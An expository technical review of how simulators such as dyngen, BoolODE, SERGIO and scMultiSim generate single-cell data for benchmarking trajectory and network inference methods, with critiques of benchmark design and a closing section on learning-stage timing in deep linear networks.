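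dyngen's default settings are close to the threshold. In the source file *R/4_kinetics.R*, *k* is half of the regulator's maximum protein level, which for *n* = 2 puts two mutually repressing genes of strength 1 exactly at *G* = 1. The strength multiplies ν, so any higher value makes equal expression unstable. The manual's standard branching component also makes each module activate itself. *Classification of transient behaviours in a time-dependent toggle switch model* analyses a pair of genes with both kinds of link and finds two stable states over a wide range of parameters.

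The equations alone cannot send cells down different branches. In them, a cell that starts with exactly equal amounts of both proteins keeps them equal forever, even if that state is unstable. dyngen simulates individual molecules because random events are needed to make the amounts differ. *Balancing a genetic toggle switch by real-time feedback control and periodic forcing* describes an engineered circuit of two mutually repressing genes, *lacI* and *tetR*, in which cells that start with neither protein also end up at random in one of two states.

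### One reaction at a time

Gillespie's algorithm simulates a cell as a series of single reactions. It adds up the propensities of all possible reactions and draws a random number *r* between 0 and 1. The waiting time until the next reaction is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\text{total propensity}}\,\ln\frac{1}{r}$$

It then picks a reaction at random, with probabilities in proportion to the propensities, updates the molecule counts and starts again.

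In the two-gene model with β = 100 and 20 molecules of each protein, each protein is made at a rate of 100/(1 + 2²) = 20 molecules per hour and lost at the same rate, so the total propensity is 80 per hour. If the random number is 0.5, the next reaction comes after ln(2)/80 hours, or about 31 seconds. All four reactions are equally likely, and in this example the draw picks production of *x*.

The cell now has 21 molecules of *x*, which lowers the production rate of *y* to 18.5 per hour. Suppose the random number is 0.2, which gives a waiting time of 73 seconds, and the cell then loses a molecule of *y*.

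| Propensity (per hour) | *x* = 20, *y* = 20 | *x* = 21, *y* = 20 | *x* = 21, *y* = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make *x* | 20 | 20 | 21.7 |
| Lose *x* | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Make *y* | 20 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| Lose *y* | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Total | 80 | 79.5 | 80.2 |

After two reactions, the cell makes *x* faster than it loses it, and the reverse is true for *y*. Chance could easily reverse such a small lead, but the lead tends to grow, and eventually one protein shuts down the other. Another run with different random numbers is just as likely to end on the other branch.

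Simulating each reaction separately is slow when a cell has thousands of genes. By default, dyngen uses an approximation that advances time in 30-second steps and carries out all the reactions in each step together.

Cannoodt and colleagues warn that cells can switch branches in dyngen's simplest bifurcating network, and that users who want irreversible decisions must add safeguards.

### From simulated molecules to a dataset

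A finished run contains the full history of one cell, but a real experiment captures each cell once and detects only some of its RNA. To imitate the experiment, dyngen first picks moments from the runs to serve as the sampled cells. For a snapshot experiment, it samples cells from each part of the trajectory in proportion to that part's length. For a time-series experiment, it samples cells from separate time windows, eight by default.

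Next, dyngen gives each cell a total RNA count drawn from a real dataset and samples that many molecules from the cell. The capture rate varies by about 5% between kinds of molecule. Genes with few molecules often have a count of zero, as they do in real data.

dyngen samples 1,000 cells from 32 simulation runs by default, about 31 per run. Many of the "cells" are therefore the same simulated cell at different times, and only about 16 runs would follow each branch of an even bifurcation. The dataset thus contains less independent information about branching than 1,000 real cells would.

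### What the simulator records

dyngen can store several things that no sequencing experiment measures:

- The time in the simulation at which it sampled each cell.
- The cell's branch and its position along that branch.
- The propensity of every reaction, which gives the true rate at which each gene's RNA is rising or falling.
- The strength of every regulatory link in that particular cell.

dyngen measures the last of these by setting the regulator to zero and calculating how much the target's transcription changes, as a fraction of its maximum rate. The result runs from −1 for complete repression to 1 for full activation. In a cell of the two-gene model with 20 molecules of each protein, both links have a strength of −0.8. In a cell with 99 molecules of *x* and 1 of *y*, the repression of *y* by *x* has a strength of −0.99 and the reverse link only −0.01. Both cells have the same gene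 network, but one of its two links is practically inactive in the second cell.

The time and the propensities are exact, but each cell's branch and position are less certain. To assign them, dyngen runs a separate reference simulation without noise, allowing only the appropriate modules to change on each part of the path. It then matches each cell to the point on the reference whose expression correlates best with the cell's own. Near a branching point, where the two branches still look alike, dyngen could assign a cell to the wrong branch, so a trajectory method that disagrees with the label there may be correct.

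### Three demonstrations

Cannoodt and colleagues used these records to test three kinds of method whose results had lacked a known answer for comparison. They present the tests as illustrations of what dyngen can do, not as full benchmarks.

Trajectory alignment methods match corresponding points on two trajectories, such as those of healthy and diseased cells. The dyngen paper tested them on 40 simulated datasets, each with two linear trajectories that shared a gene network but had different reaction rates. cellAlign, which smooths and rescales the data before matching, did significantly better than dynamic time warping, the general method it builds on.

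The score compares the relative positions of matched cells and is perfect when the cells in every match have the same relative position. A program that ignored gene expression and matched cells only by their relative position would therefore get a perfect score. The test can't show whether a method would detect that a patient's cells stop halfway along the path, although the paper gives detecting this as a reason for aligning trajectories.

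The team ran the RNA velocity programs velocyto and scVelo on 42 datasets, three from each of the 14 ready-made networks. For each gene, they correlated the estimated velocity with the true velocity across cells. They also measured how well the average velocity of neighbouring cells aligned with the true trajectory, using the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means the directions match, and 0 means they are at right angles.

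The results for single genes were poor, with a 75th percentile of 0.156, compared with a 25th percentile of 0.606 for overall direction. A method can do well on direction and badly on single genes because the direction score combines many genes and cells, so random errors can cancel.

For example, suppose each gene's estimated velocity has a correlation of 0.15 with its true velocity, and the errors are independent. In one cell with many genes, the cosine between the estimated and true directions is also about 0.15. Averaging 50 cells at the same point on the path leaves the true signal unchanged but shrinks the errors by a factor of about seven, which raises the cosine to about 0.73. Averaging would not remove errors that all the cells share.

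A biologist could therefore use velocity to decide which end of a trajectory is the start, which Weinreb and colleagues showed cannot be determined from the density of cells. But an individual gene's velocity is weak evidence that the cell is switching that gene on. The simulation may even make the methods look better than they are, because dyngen gives each gene constant splicing and decay rates, as RNA velocity methods usually assume. The comments in the 2022 source file also list a half-life of ten minutes for unspliced RNA, while the code uses two hours. The longer half-life leaves about twelve times as much unspliced RNA relative to mature RNA, and velocity methods depend on the unspliced counts.

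Another benchmark, again on 42 datasets, compared three methods for inferring cell-specific networks, which show the regulatory links active in each cell. pySCENIC did best, followed by LIONESS and SSN. SSN compares gene correlations calculated with and without a given cell, but removing one cell from a large dataset changes them so little that the difference is mostly noise.

The team could not test pySCENIC and LIONESS in their usual form, because both normally rely on the short DNA sequences to which transcription factors bind, and dyngen does not simulate DNA sequences. pySCENIC normally checks its links against these sequences, so the team skipped that check. LIONESS by default uses a network method that needs them, so the team ran it with simple correlations instead. The ranking might differ on real data, where both methods could use the sequence information.

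### What dyngen leaves out

The largest assumption is that each cell is well mixed and independent of the others. In a well-mixed cell, a protein can act on any gene as soon as the cell has made it, without needing time to travel. Independent cells never exchange signals, although real cells often influence one another's fate. Cannoodt and colleagues suggest splitting cells into compartments and letting them exchange molecules to study cell division, communication and migration.

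The simulated cells also don't divide or die, so the simulation has no equivalent of the term *R* in Weinreb and colleagues' equation. That term makes real snapshots hard to interpret. In a simulated snapshot, the sampling rule determines how many cells appear on each part of the path, so the data have fewer of the gaps and crowded regions that real processes can produce.

dyngen does include some hidden information, because proteins control transcription but the final dataset contains only RNA. It has no counterpart to the packing of DNA. Cells also have nearly identical reaction rates, with a default variation of 0.5% between runs.

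### A recent test on ten simulated bifurcations

Developers still test new methods on dyngen, and dynverse (2026) lists new releases in March and April 2026. *RENGE infers gene regulatory networks using time-series single-cell RNA-seq data* (Ishikawa, Sugino and colleagues, 2023) used dyngen to simulate more than 600 gene networks to test a method that reconstructs them, and found that the method's accuracy depended on the module network. *GraphVelo allows for accurate inference of multimodal velocities and molecular mechanisms* (2025) used three dyngen datasets of 1,000 cells, along with a separate simulation of two mutually repressing genes. *Exploratory trajectory inference reveals convergent lineages for CD8 T cells* (2025) used six dyngen topologies.

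*FIERCE* (Calderoni, Romano and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on ten simulated datasets of 5,000 cells. The method estimates a cell's potency (its remaining ability to turn into other kinds of cell) from how widely its gene activity spreads over a network of interacting proteins. It then uses RNA velocity to predict how potency will change, so the user doesn't have to name a starting cell.

Every dataset had a single bifurcation, about 10,000 genes and six sections, each with its own set of rising transcription factors. The score was the share of these transcription factors that rose along the cell-to-cell moves a method predicted. FIERCE had the highest median score, followed by Monocle 3, Slingshot and RNA velocity as calculated by scVelo. When the team cut five of the datasets to as few as 500 cells, FIERCE and RNA velocity became less accurate, while the accuracy of Slingshot and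 Monocle 3 stayed fairly stable.

The team gave FIERCE the true gene network of each simulation in place of the protein network it normally uses. This was a clear advantage over the other methods, which received nothing comparable, and no one with real data has such a network. Rerunning FIERCE with a shuffled network would show how much of its lead came from having the true one.

The score is also lenient about direction, because it counts only predicted moves within a section or to the next one and leaves out moves to an earlier section or to the other branch. If a method sent 400 of a section's 500 cells back to the previous section, its score would depend only on the other 100. This omission matters because FIERCE's main claimed advantage is finding the direction without help.

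Ten datasets are enough to detect a large, consistent difference between methods, but not a small one. If two methods were equally good, a given one would win all ten comparisons about once in a thousand tests, but it would win at least eight about 5% of the time. All ten datasets have the same topology, so they provide no evidence about cycles or larger trees. The result supports only the claim that FIERCE can follow the expected rise of regulator genes along a simple bifurcation when it has plenty of cells and the true network.

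Calderoni and colleagues also tested the four methods on real mouse blood cells. Genetic barcodes had marked the descendants of each original cell, so the team knew what 21,726 of the cells were likely to become. They used an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to measure how well each method predicted these fates.

| Method | Rank on simulated bifurcations | Mean F1 on mouse blood cells |
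|---|---|---|
| FIERCE | 1 | 0.52 |
| Monocle 3 | 2 | 0.48 |
| Slingshot | 3 | 0.44 |
| RNA velocity | 4 | 0.54 |

RNA velocity came last on the simulated cells and first on the real blood cells, slightly ahead of FIERCE. The results don't contradict each other, because the scores measure different things and the blood data have many more branches. But someone who chose a method for the blood cells from the simulated ranking would have rejected the one that best predicted their fates.

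## Do simulated cells behave like real ones? BoolODE, SERGIO and SimBench

Methods ranked differently on dyngen's simulated cells than on real blood cells, which raises the question of what makes a simulation a fair test. Simulated data need to contain the difficulties that separate good methods from bad ones, and they should not favour one method by design, but they don't have to resemble real data in every respect.

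### Boolean rules turned into equations

The simulator BoolODE comes from BEELINE, a 2020 benchmark of 12 algorithms that infer gene regulatory networks from single-cell data. Network inference is a different task from trajectory inference but often depends on it, because eight of the 12 algorithms need the order of the cells as input.

BoolODE starts from a Boolean model, in which every gene is either on or off and a rule gives its state. For example, gene X might be on if P or Q is on and R is off. The three regulators can occupy X's promoter in eight combinations, and the rule turns the gene on in three of them: P alone, Q alone, and P with Q. BoolODE sets the transcription rate to the maximum rate *m* times the probability that the promoter is in one of those three states:

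$$\frac{dX}{dt} = m\,\frac{P + Q + PQ}{(1+P)(1+Q)(1+R)} - \lambda X$$

Here λ is the decay rate, and *P*, *Q* and *R* are protein amounts scaled like ν in dyngen. A second equation describes the protein made from X's RNA. BoolODE turns both into stochastic differential equations by adding noise proportional to the square root of the amount present. With *P* = 4 and no *Q* or *R*, the gene is transcribed at 4/5, or 80%, of its maximum rate. Adding *R* = 4 cuts that to 4/25, or 16%.

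The older simulator GeneNetWeaver uses equations of the same form, but it draws the activity of each promoter state at random between 0 and 1. If it draws 0.6 for the state in which both P and R are bound, and the other states are unchanged, the gene runs at (4 + 0.6 × 16)/25, or 54%, when both proteins are present. R then represses X only weakly, and weak repression between two genes may not be enough to split cells into two branches.

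The BEELINE team ran GeneNetWeaver on six small networks from dynverse, each designed to produce a known topology, and saw no trajectories in two-dimensional plots of the results. BoolODE's plots of the same networks showed the expected paths. The comparison is informative because both simulators used the same networks, but the team judged the plots by eye and had built BoolODE themselves. They also ran GeneNetWeaver with its default perturbation, a random shift in every gene's basal activity that the program removes halfway through the run. GeneNetWeaver was originally meant to simulate measurements of bulk tissue, and the shift may well hide a developmental path. Repeating the test without the shift would show whether the random promoter activities caused the failure.

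Later work has accepted that BoolODE outperformed GeneNetWeaver. *Topological benchmarking of algorithms to infer gene regulatory networks* (2024) repeats the claim and reuses the BEELINE settings. GeneNetWeaver has also been influential. According to *Approaches for Benchmarking Single-Cell Gene Regulatory Network Methods* (2024), Nguyen and colleagues used it to generate all 139 simulated datasets in a comparison of 15 methods, some of which rely on pseudotime. If those datasets contain no trajectory, a pseudotime method's low score is weak evidence of how it would perform on developing cells.

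BoolODE has one clear advantage over dyngen's default settings: it takes each cell from a separate run, so 2,000 cells have 2,000 independent histories. However, all cells and genes in a dataset share the same reaction rates. The team tried giving each cell its own rates, but the cells then varied so much that the data no longer showed the model's steady states. They kept the shared rates to preserve these known states, so the simulated cells lack a kind of variation that real cells probably have.

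### The same algorithms on three kinds of data

BEELINE tested the algorithms on synthetic networks, on published Boolean models of real developmental processes, and on real cells.

| Data | Reference network | Source of cell order | Best algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Six small networks from dynverse | Exact simulation time | SINCERITIES (best on four of six) |
| Curated | Four published Boolean models | Pseudotime from Slingshot | GENIE3, GRNBoost2, PIDC |
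| Real | DNA-binding experiments and databases of gene interactions | Estimated pseudotime | GENIE3, GRNBoost2, PIDC |

The main score on simulated data was the area under the precision-recall curve divided by the area expected from random guessing, so a score of 1 is no better than chance. The three best algorithms on the synthetic networks, SINCERITIES, SCRIBE and SINGE, scored close to 1 on all four curated models, so choosing an algorithm for the curated models from the synthetic results alone would have led to the wrong choice.

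Exact cell times explain some of this reversal. All three algorithms use the order of the cells, and on the synthetic data they received the exact simulation times. When the team shuffled the times within a window, accuracy generally fell, most of all for these three. But on the curated data without added zeros, Slingshot's pseudotime correlated highly with the true time, so timing errors may not be the whole explanation. Running the algorithms on the curated data with exact times would separate the effects of timing and the network.

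The score also makes some networks look harder than others, because random guessing does better on a dense network and leaves less room for improvement. The curated model of the developing cortex has 14 links among five genes, and five genes allow only 20 links from one gene to another. If none of the 14 connects a gene to itself, random guesses are right 70% of the time and a perfect algorithm would score just 1.43. In a network with 2% of the possible links, a perfect algorithm would score 50. Only four of the 12 algorithms beat chance on the cortex model, which is poor, but the sizes of the scores can't be compared between networks.

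GENIE3, GRNBoost2 and PIDC, which don't use pseudotime, performed best on both the curated models and the real cells. This is the benchmark's best evidence that a simulation can predict which methods will work in practice. But the team ran only six algorithms on real data and chose them largely by their simulated scores, so the benchmark could have missed algorithms that do badly on simulated cells but well on real ones. One of the six, PPCOR, was among the top four on both kinds of simulated data but barely beat chance on real cells.

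Even the top-scoring methods did poorly against reference networks from the matching cell type, where most scores were close to 1 and none exceeded 1.5. Some of those networks contain more than half of all possible links, so the highest possible score on them is below 2. The reference networks are also imperfect, because a protein can bind near a gene without regulating it.

### SERGIO: moving cells between steady states

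Like BoolODE, SERGIO simulates cells from a gene network, but it handles larger networks. *scPRINT* (2025) puts the practical limit at a few dozen genes for BoolODE and about a thousand for SERGIO. *SERGIO* (Dibaeinia and Sinha, 2020) presents the simulator as an answer to those that imitate the statistics of real data without modeling the regulation that produces them.

It is based on the chemical Langevin equation, an approximation to the reaction-by-reaction method that dyngen uses. For a gene whose molecules appear at rate *P* and decay at rate λ*x*, the standard form is

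$$dx = (P - \lambda x)\,dt + \sqrt{P}\,dW_1 + \sqrt{\lambda x}\,dW_2$$

The first term is the average change, and the other two are random fluctuations in production and loss. With 20 molecules, *P* = 20 per hour and λ = 1 per hour, in six minutes a cell makes about two molecules and loses about two. The average change is zero, with a standard deviation of √(2 + 2), or 2. SERGIO simulates this as a smooth random movement rather than as four or so separate reactions. Regulation acts by changing *P*, as *Dissecting crosstalk induced by cell-cell communication using single-cell transcriptomic data* (2025) explains.

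The approximation works badly for genes with very few molecules. If a gene makes and loses molecules one at a time and averages 0.5 per cell, about 61% of cells have none at any moment. A Gaussian curve with the same average and spread would put about a quarter of the cells below zero, which is impossible, and would not produce a cluster at exactly zero. *One model fits all* (2023), which presents a rival simulator, argues that the Gaussian noise in both SERGIO and BoolODE cannot reproduce the zeros that arise from the biology itself. This is a serious weakness because zeros are common in real single-cell data.

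SERGIO's user supplies the network and a production rate for each master regulator, a gene that no other gene in the network controls. *SPREd*, which uses SERGIO to simulate data for inferring networks, describes setting these rates separately for each cell type. Each set of rates leads to a steady state, in which production balances loss on average. When the rates change, cells move from one steady state towards another, and the cells captured on the way form a trajectory.

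A simplified example without noise shows how the network shapes that path. A master regulator M has a steady level of 1 in cell type A and 4 in cell type B. It activates a target T, whose production rate is 5*M*²/(*M*² + 4), and both molecules decay at a rate of 1 per hour. T therefore has the same steady levels as M. After the switch from A to B, M takes about 42 minutes to get halfway, to 2.5. By then T has reached only about 1.7, less than a quarter of the way. Because the target lags behind its regulator, a cell in the middle of the path is not an even mixture of the two cell types.

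After simulating the cells, SERGIO can add technical noise like that in real measurements. *TransMarker* (2025) lists the steps as adding outliers, adding dropouts (extra zeros for molecules that the sequencing missed) and converting the data to molecule counts. The underlying network and the true cell states stay the same, so a researcher can measure how much accuracy a method loses as the noise increases.

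Dibaeinia and Sinha report that SERGIO's simulated data are statistically comparable to real data from several sequencing technologies. *scPRINT* rates SERGIO's output as closer to real expression data than BoolODE's, but still not similar to it. Both judgements can be right, because simulated data can match real data in the share of zeros but not in how genes vary together. The scPRINT model was trained on 50 million real cells, and the paper argues that such a model gains little from its training when the test data are unrealistic. This argument is convenient for the model's developers but reasonable, because a model can use what it learned from real cells only if the test data share the relevant patterns.

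### A tree put in by hand

Some simulators let the user specify the trajectory directly. To simulate several cell types, *scMultiSim* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) requires at least a differentiation tree, and it comes with trees of one, three and five end points. Each simulated cell has a list of numbers. Some depend on the cell's place in the tree, and others on the gene network, the cell's neighbours or random variation. Each gene has a matching list of weights. The program multiplies the two lists to get the rates at which the gene switches on, switches off and makes RNA.

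The tree and the network are in separate parts of the list, so the user can test a method by changing one and keeping the other. Li and colleagues generated 144 main datasets from 12 combinations of settings, three population structures and four random seeds, so they could see how a method responds to one factor at a time.

In scMultiSim, the user specifies the tree that cells follow, whereas in dyngen and BoolODE the trajectory emerges from the regulatory network. If a researcher deletes the links through which two genes repress each other, a branch that depends on those links disappears in dyngen or BoolODE but remains in scMultiSim. A user-specified tree can therefore test whether a method recovers the shape of the data, but not whether the inferred network explains why the cells separate. SERGIO falls between these cases, since the user chooses the master regulators' rates in each cell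 type and the network determines how the other genes respond.

Both kinds of ground truth can fail to match the simulated data. A hand-drawn tree may include a branch that the data barely contain. When Li and colleagues reduced the share of each cell's numbers that depend on the tree, the trajectory became vague, but the true tree stayed the same. A method that reports no branch in such data scores lower, even though the measurements may support that answer. With an emergent trajectory, the intended branch may never form, as seems to have happened with GeneNetWeaver, so researchers have to check that the path exists before using it as ground truth.

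### SimBench: comparing simulated and real data

Most simulators that Li and colleagues call reference-based instead fit a statistical model to a real dataset and generate new cells from the model. *A benchmark study of simulation methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (Cao, Yang and Yang, 2021) used a framework called SimBench to test how well this works, with 12 simulators and 35 real datasets.

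They split each dataset in half at random. A simulator learned from one half, and the team compared its output with the other half, so a simulator could not do well simply by memorising the cells it had seen. There were four sets of criteria:

- Data properties, such as the total count per cell, the share of zeros, correlations between genes, and the relationship between a gene's mean and its variance. There were 13 of these.
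- Biological signals, mainly the proportion of genes that differ between groups of cells.
- Running time and memory.
- Applicability, such as whether the user can simulate several groups and control the differences between them.

To compare a property, the team estimated its distribution in the simulated and real data as two smooth curves, *f*₁ and *f*₂, and calculated

$$T = \int \left[f_1(x) - f_2(x)\right]^2 dx$$

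SimBench used this quantity to calculate a test statistic, then rescaled the statistics so that the closest match among all the simulators and datasets scored 1 and the worst scored 0. A score of 1 could therefore still be a poor match. Comparing the two real halves with each other would give a more useful upper limit, because no simulator can be expected to match real data more closely than another sample of the same real cells.

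No simulator was best at everything. ZINB-WaVE, SPARSim and SymSim reproduced the data properties best overall. zingeR and scDesign ranked lower on those properties but preserved differences between groups well. Four of the 12 simulators produced almost no such differences, whatever the proportion in the real data, so a method tested on their output would have very few to detect.

Most simulators reproduced simple properties, such as the share of zeros in each cell, fairly well. They did worse on relationships between properties, such as that between a gene's mean and variance. Many trajectory analyses begin by selecting the most variable genes, so a simulator that gets the variances wrong may change which genes they use. None preserved the variation between patients within one cell type. The simulators also reproduced some properties, including correlations between genes, less accurately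 as the number of cells increased.

SimBench provides little direct evidence about the simulators used to test trajectory methods. Cao and colleagues left out SERGIO, dyngen and PROSSTT because these need a gene network or a lineage tree as input. SimBench covers only one of the four simulators in the 2019 comparison of trajectory methods, Splatter, through its basic model, Splat. For most simulators, the team simulated and scored each cell type separately, which leaves out the transitions between types. None of the 13 properties measures whether cells lie on a path or in what order. The closest is the distribution of correlations between cells, which shows how often cells resemble each other but not which cells do.

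### Data that are too clean

Van den Berge, Roux de Bézieux and colleagues (2020) are unusually open about this problem in *Trajectory-based differential expression analysis for single-cell sequencing data*. They used dynverse to simulate data for testing tradeSeq, a method that finds genes whose expression changes along a trajectory or differs between its branches. They call the data relatively "clean", citing the high accuracy of most methods as evidence. The simulated cells are spread almost evenly along each branch, and the branches often have similar numbers of cells, whereas real tissue may be much less even.

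A trajectory method can look more accurate on clean data than on data with many missing values, and BEELINE measured the difference. It added zeros to the curated datasets by taking the lower half of each gene's values and setting each one to zero with a probability of 50%, which erased about a quarter of the data. A harsher version took the lowest 70% of each gene's values and used a probability of 70%, which erased about half. Slingshot's pseudotime closely matched the true time before the zeros were added, but the correlation then fell considerably for three of the four models, although the cells and their true order had not changed.

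Four of the 12 network algorithms did worse than chance on clean data from two of the four curated models, so they had no accuracy to lose there when zeros were added. That their accuracy did not fall significantly at either level of added zeros is therefore weak evidence that they tolerate them.

Adding zeros also makes the simulated data less clean in only one way. The cells are still evenly spaced, the branches are still equal, and the cells still share the same reaction rates. A tougher test would remove most of the cells from the middle of a branch, or make one fate 20 times as common as the other, and then check whether the method still finds the path.

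### Simulators that share a method's assumptions

Developers often test a new method on data they have simulated themselves, and the result can be hard to judge. One example is BayesTraj, which Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A semi-supervised Bayesian approach for marker gene trajectory inference*.

BayesTraj needs to know the trajectory's branches and a few marker genes for each. It assumes that a marker gene on its own branch switches on along an S-shaped curve:

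$$\mu(t) = \frac{2\delta}{1 + e^{-\tau(t - t_0)}}$$

Here *t* is pseudotime, *t*₀ is the moment of activation, τ sets how sharply the gene switches on, and δ sets its expression level. On the other branches, its expression rises briefly and then falls. BayesTraj finds the pseudotimes and branch assignments that best fit these curves.

The simulated data had a three-way branch, with a distinct pattern of marker-gene activation on each path. BayesTraj had the highest rank correlation with true time among 12 methods, and it stayed accurate when half of the values were missing, while its competitors became much less accurate. The simulation solved stochastic differential equations for a gene network, so the cells did not come directly from BayesTraj's own formulas. But the data had exactly the kind of structure that BayesTraj is designed to find, and BayesTraj was given the true branches. Wang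 and colleagues therefore did not score it on topology, but knowing the branches also helps a method order cells.

Wang and colleagues did test how much BayesTraj depends on this information. When they specified two branches, or only one, its accuracy fell but remained reasonable. This is good evidence that an incomplete tree doesn't ruin the ordering. It doesn't show what happens when the tree is wrong, for example because it has an extra branch, or when a marker gene is assigned to the wrong fate. They acknowledge that a wrong topology could bias the result, and that their curves may not fit genes that oscillate or peak more than once. Simulated cells with such genes would be a much harder test.

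The results on real cells are more persuasive. In developing mouse lung, BayesTraj assigned cells to both fates more accurately than all the competing methods, and its pseudotime correlated more strongly than theirs with two marker genes it had not used. On heart progenitor cells, it had an F1 score of 0.85 for the rarer fate, but that fate had only 12 cells, so misclassifying one more would lower recall by 8 percentage points.

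A simulator and a method can be even more closely related. *One model fits all* uses the same model to infer a gene network and to simulate cells from it, and presents this as an advantage. This does help with checking a fitted network, because the researcher can simulate cells from the network and compare them with the original real data. But if the test data come from the model, success shows only that the algorithm can recover the model's parameters. *SPREd* raises a similar concern because it trains a neural network on data from SERGIO, and any test cells from SERGIO would follow the same rules as the training data.

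Using someone else's simulator reduces the problem, but that simulator may be only partly independent. Van den Berge and colleagues describe dynverse as independently developed, yet three of its four developers co-wrote the paper.

### Do rankings survive unrealistic data?

Researchers usually defend clean data by arguing that it gives every method the same advantage, so the scores may be too high but the ranking is still right. Van den Berge and colleagues argue this about their own simulations. The argument is plausible when the methods differ in something the simulator represents well. For example, Slingshot found the correct topology in all ten simulated bifurcations in that study, while Monocle 2 failed in three. A method that misses a branch in clean data is unlikely to find it in noisy data.

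The correlations of 0.5 to 0.9 between data sources in the 2019 comparison also partly support the defence. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, two methods picked at random would rank in the same order on both sources about 86% of the time at a correlation of 0.9 and 67% of the time at 0.5, compared with 50% by chance. Simulated data can therefore help eliminate weak methods, but they are much less reliable for choosing between two good ones.

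The argument fails when a simulator removes a difficulty that affects some methods more than others. Exact times help only the methods that use time, and in BEELINE those methods led on the synthetic networks but dropped to near chance on the curated ones. Marker genes that switch cleanly help BayesTraj more than a method that doesn't use marker genes. Li and colleagues say that scMultiSim gives "overall consistent results or new insights" on tasks that others had already benchmarked, but that wording could describe disagreement with the earlier benchmarks as well as agreement.

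Developers can test the defence without real data by degrading the simulation in steps and checking whether the ranking of methods changes. Wang and colleagues raised the share of missing values from 10% to 60%, and the BEELINE team shuffled the cell times over wider and wider windows. If the ranking holds at every step, developers can put some trust in the ranking from clean data, at least for that kind of flaw. If two methods swap places, users need to know how noisy their own data are before choosing between them.

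## Deep linear networks, where the time of each transition can be calculated

The simulators in the last two sections let a researcher choose the path that cells follow. Deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices without nonlinearities, allow a stricter test because a formula gives the time of each transition. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived this formula for two-layer networks in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

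Depth adds nothing to what such a network can compute, but it does change the training, because the effect of adjusting a weight in one layer depends on the weights in the other. The loss can stay almost flat for a long time and then drop sharply, as it does in many nonlinear networks. A tester can therefore run a stage detector on a network with realistic-looking plateaus and compare its boundaries with calculated times. (Mathematicians also know the true local learning coefficient of these networks, which makes them a test for that measure as well.)

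### Splitting a task into modes

The formula treats the task as a set of independent parts, called modes. To find them, we start with the input-output correlation matrix, which records how strongly each input goes with each output in the training data. Singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum of modes. Each mode links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs, and has a strength called its singular value.

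*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses the example of a network that receives the name of a living thing and must predict its properties. The table shows a version with seven properties.

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
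| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This table has four modes. The strongest, with a singular value of 2.65, describes what the four items have in common. The next, with a singular value of 1.73, separates animals from plants. The last two, each with a singular value of 1, separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. Broader distinctions have larger singular values because they account for more of the table.

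### How one mode grows

The network predicts *W*₂*W*₁*x* for an input *x*, and gradient descent adjusts both matrices to reduce the squared error. If the learning rate is small, training is close to a smooth flow:

$$\tau\frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^{T}\left(\Sigma - W_2W_1C\right), \qquad \tau\frac{dW_2}{dt} = \left(\Sigma - W_2W_1C\right)W_1^{T}$$

Σ is the input-output correlation matrix and *C* is the input correlation matrix. Time *t* is measured in passes through the training data, and τ is one divided by the learning rate.

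The next assumption is that the inputs are whitened, meaning they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. *C* is then the identity matrix and drops out. The living things satisfy this assumption if each has its own input unit. If the inputs were correlated, the modes of Σ alone would not determine the course of training.

Saxe and colleagues also assume that the initial weights are aligned with the modes. Each mode has its own direction in the hidden layer, at right angles to the directions of the others, so the modes don't compete. Two numbers then describe a mode's progress. One, *p*, is the strength of the link from its input pattern to the hidden layer, and the other, *q*, is the strength of the link from the hidden layer to its output pattern. The mode's strength in the whole network is *a* = *pq*, and training moves it towards the singular value *s*:

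$$\tau\frac{dp}{dt} = q(s-pq), \qquad \tau\frac{dq}{dt} = p(s-pq)$$

The product rule turns these into one equation for *a*:

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = (p^2+q^2)(s-a)$$

The last assumption is that the two layers start out balanced, with *p* = *q*. Training keeps *p*² − *q*² constant, so layers that start equal stay equal. In that case *p*² + *q*² is 2*a*, and

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a)$$

Growth is slow at first because *a* is small, and slow again near the end because little error remains. The solution is an S-shaped curve, with *a*₀ as the starting strength:

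$$a(t) = \frac{s}{1+\left(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\right)e^{-2st/\tau}}$$

Setting *a* to *s*/2 gives the time at which the mode reaches half strength:

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\right)$$

The rise from 10% to 90% of full strength takes 4.39τ/(2*s*). The starting strength is not in this expression, so it affects when a transition starts but not how long the transition lasts.

Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on networks that did not satisfy the alignment assumption. They trained a linear network from small random weights on 32 items with 1,000 features, generated from a branching tree, and the formula's curves approximated the results reasonably well. A tanh network behaved similarly on the same task, though they warn that the similarity probably depends on the problem.

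### Three modes and two starting strengths

Suppose a task has singular values of 4, 2 and 1, and τ is 1. The table gives the calculated transition times for two starting strengths.

| Singular value | Half strength, from 0.001 | 10% to 90%, from 0.001 | Half strength, from 0.000001 | 10% to 90%, from 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 | 0.76 to 1.31 | 1.90 | 1.63 to 2.17 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.35 to 2.45 | 3.63 | 3.08 to 4.18 |
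| 1 | 3.45 | 2.35 to 4.55 | 6.91 | 5.81 to 8.01 |

With a learning rate of 0.001, τ would be 1,000, and the first set of half-strength times would be about 1,040, 1,900 and 3,450 passes through the data.

The rises last 0.55, 1.10 and 2.20 for both starting values. From a start of 0.001, the weakest mode reaches 10% before the middle one reaches 90%. From 0.000001, the gap is 0.90 between the first two rises and 1.63 between the last two. Smaller initial weights separate the stages by lengthening the waits between them.

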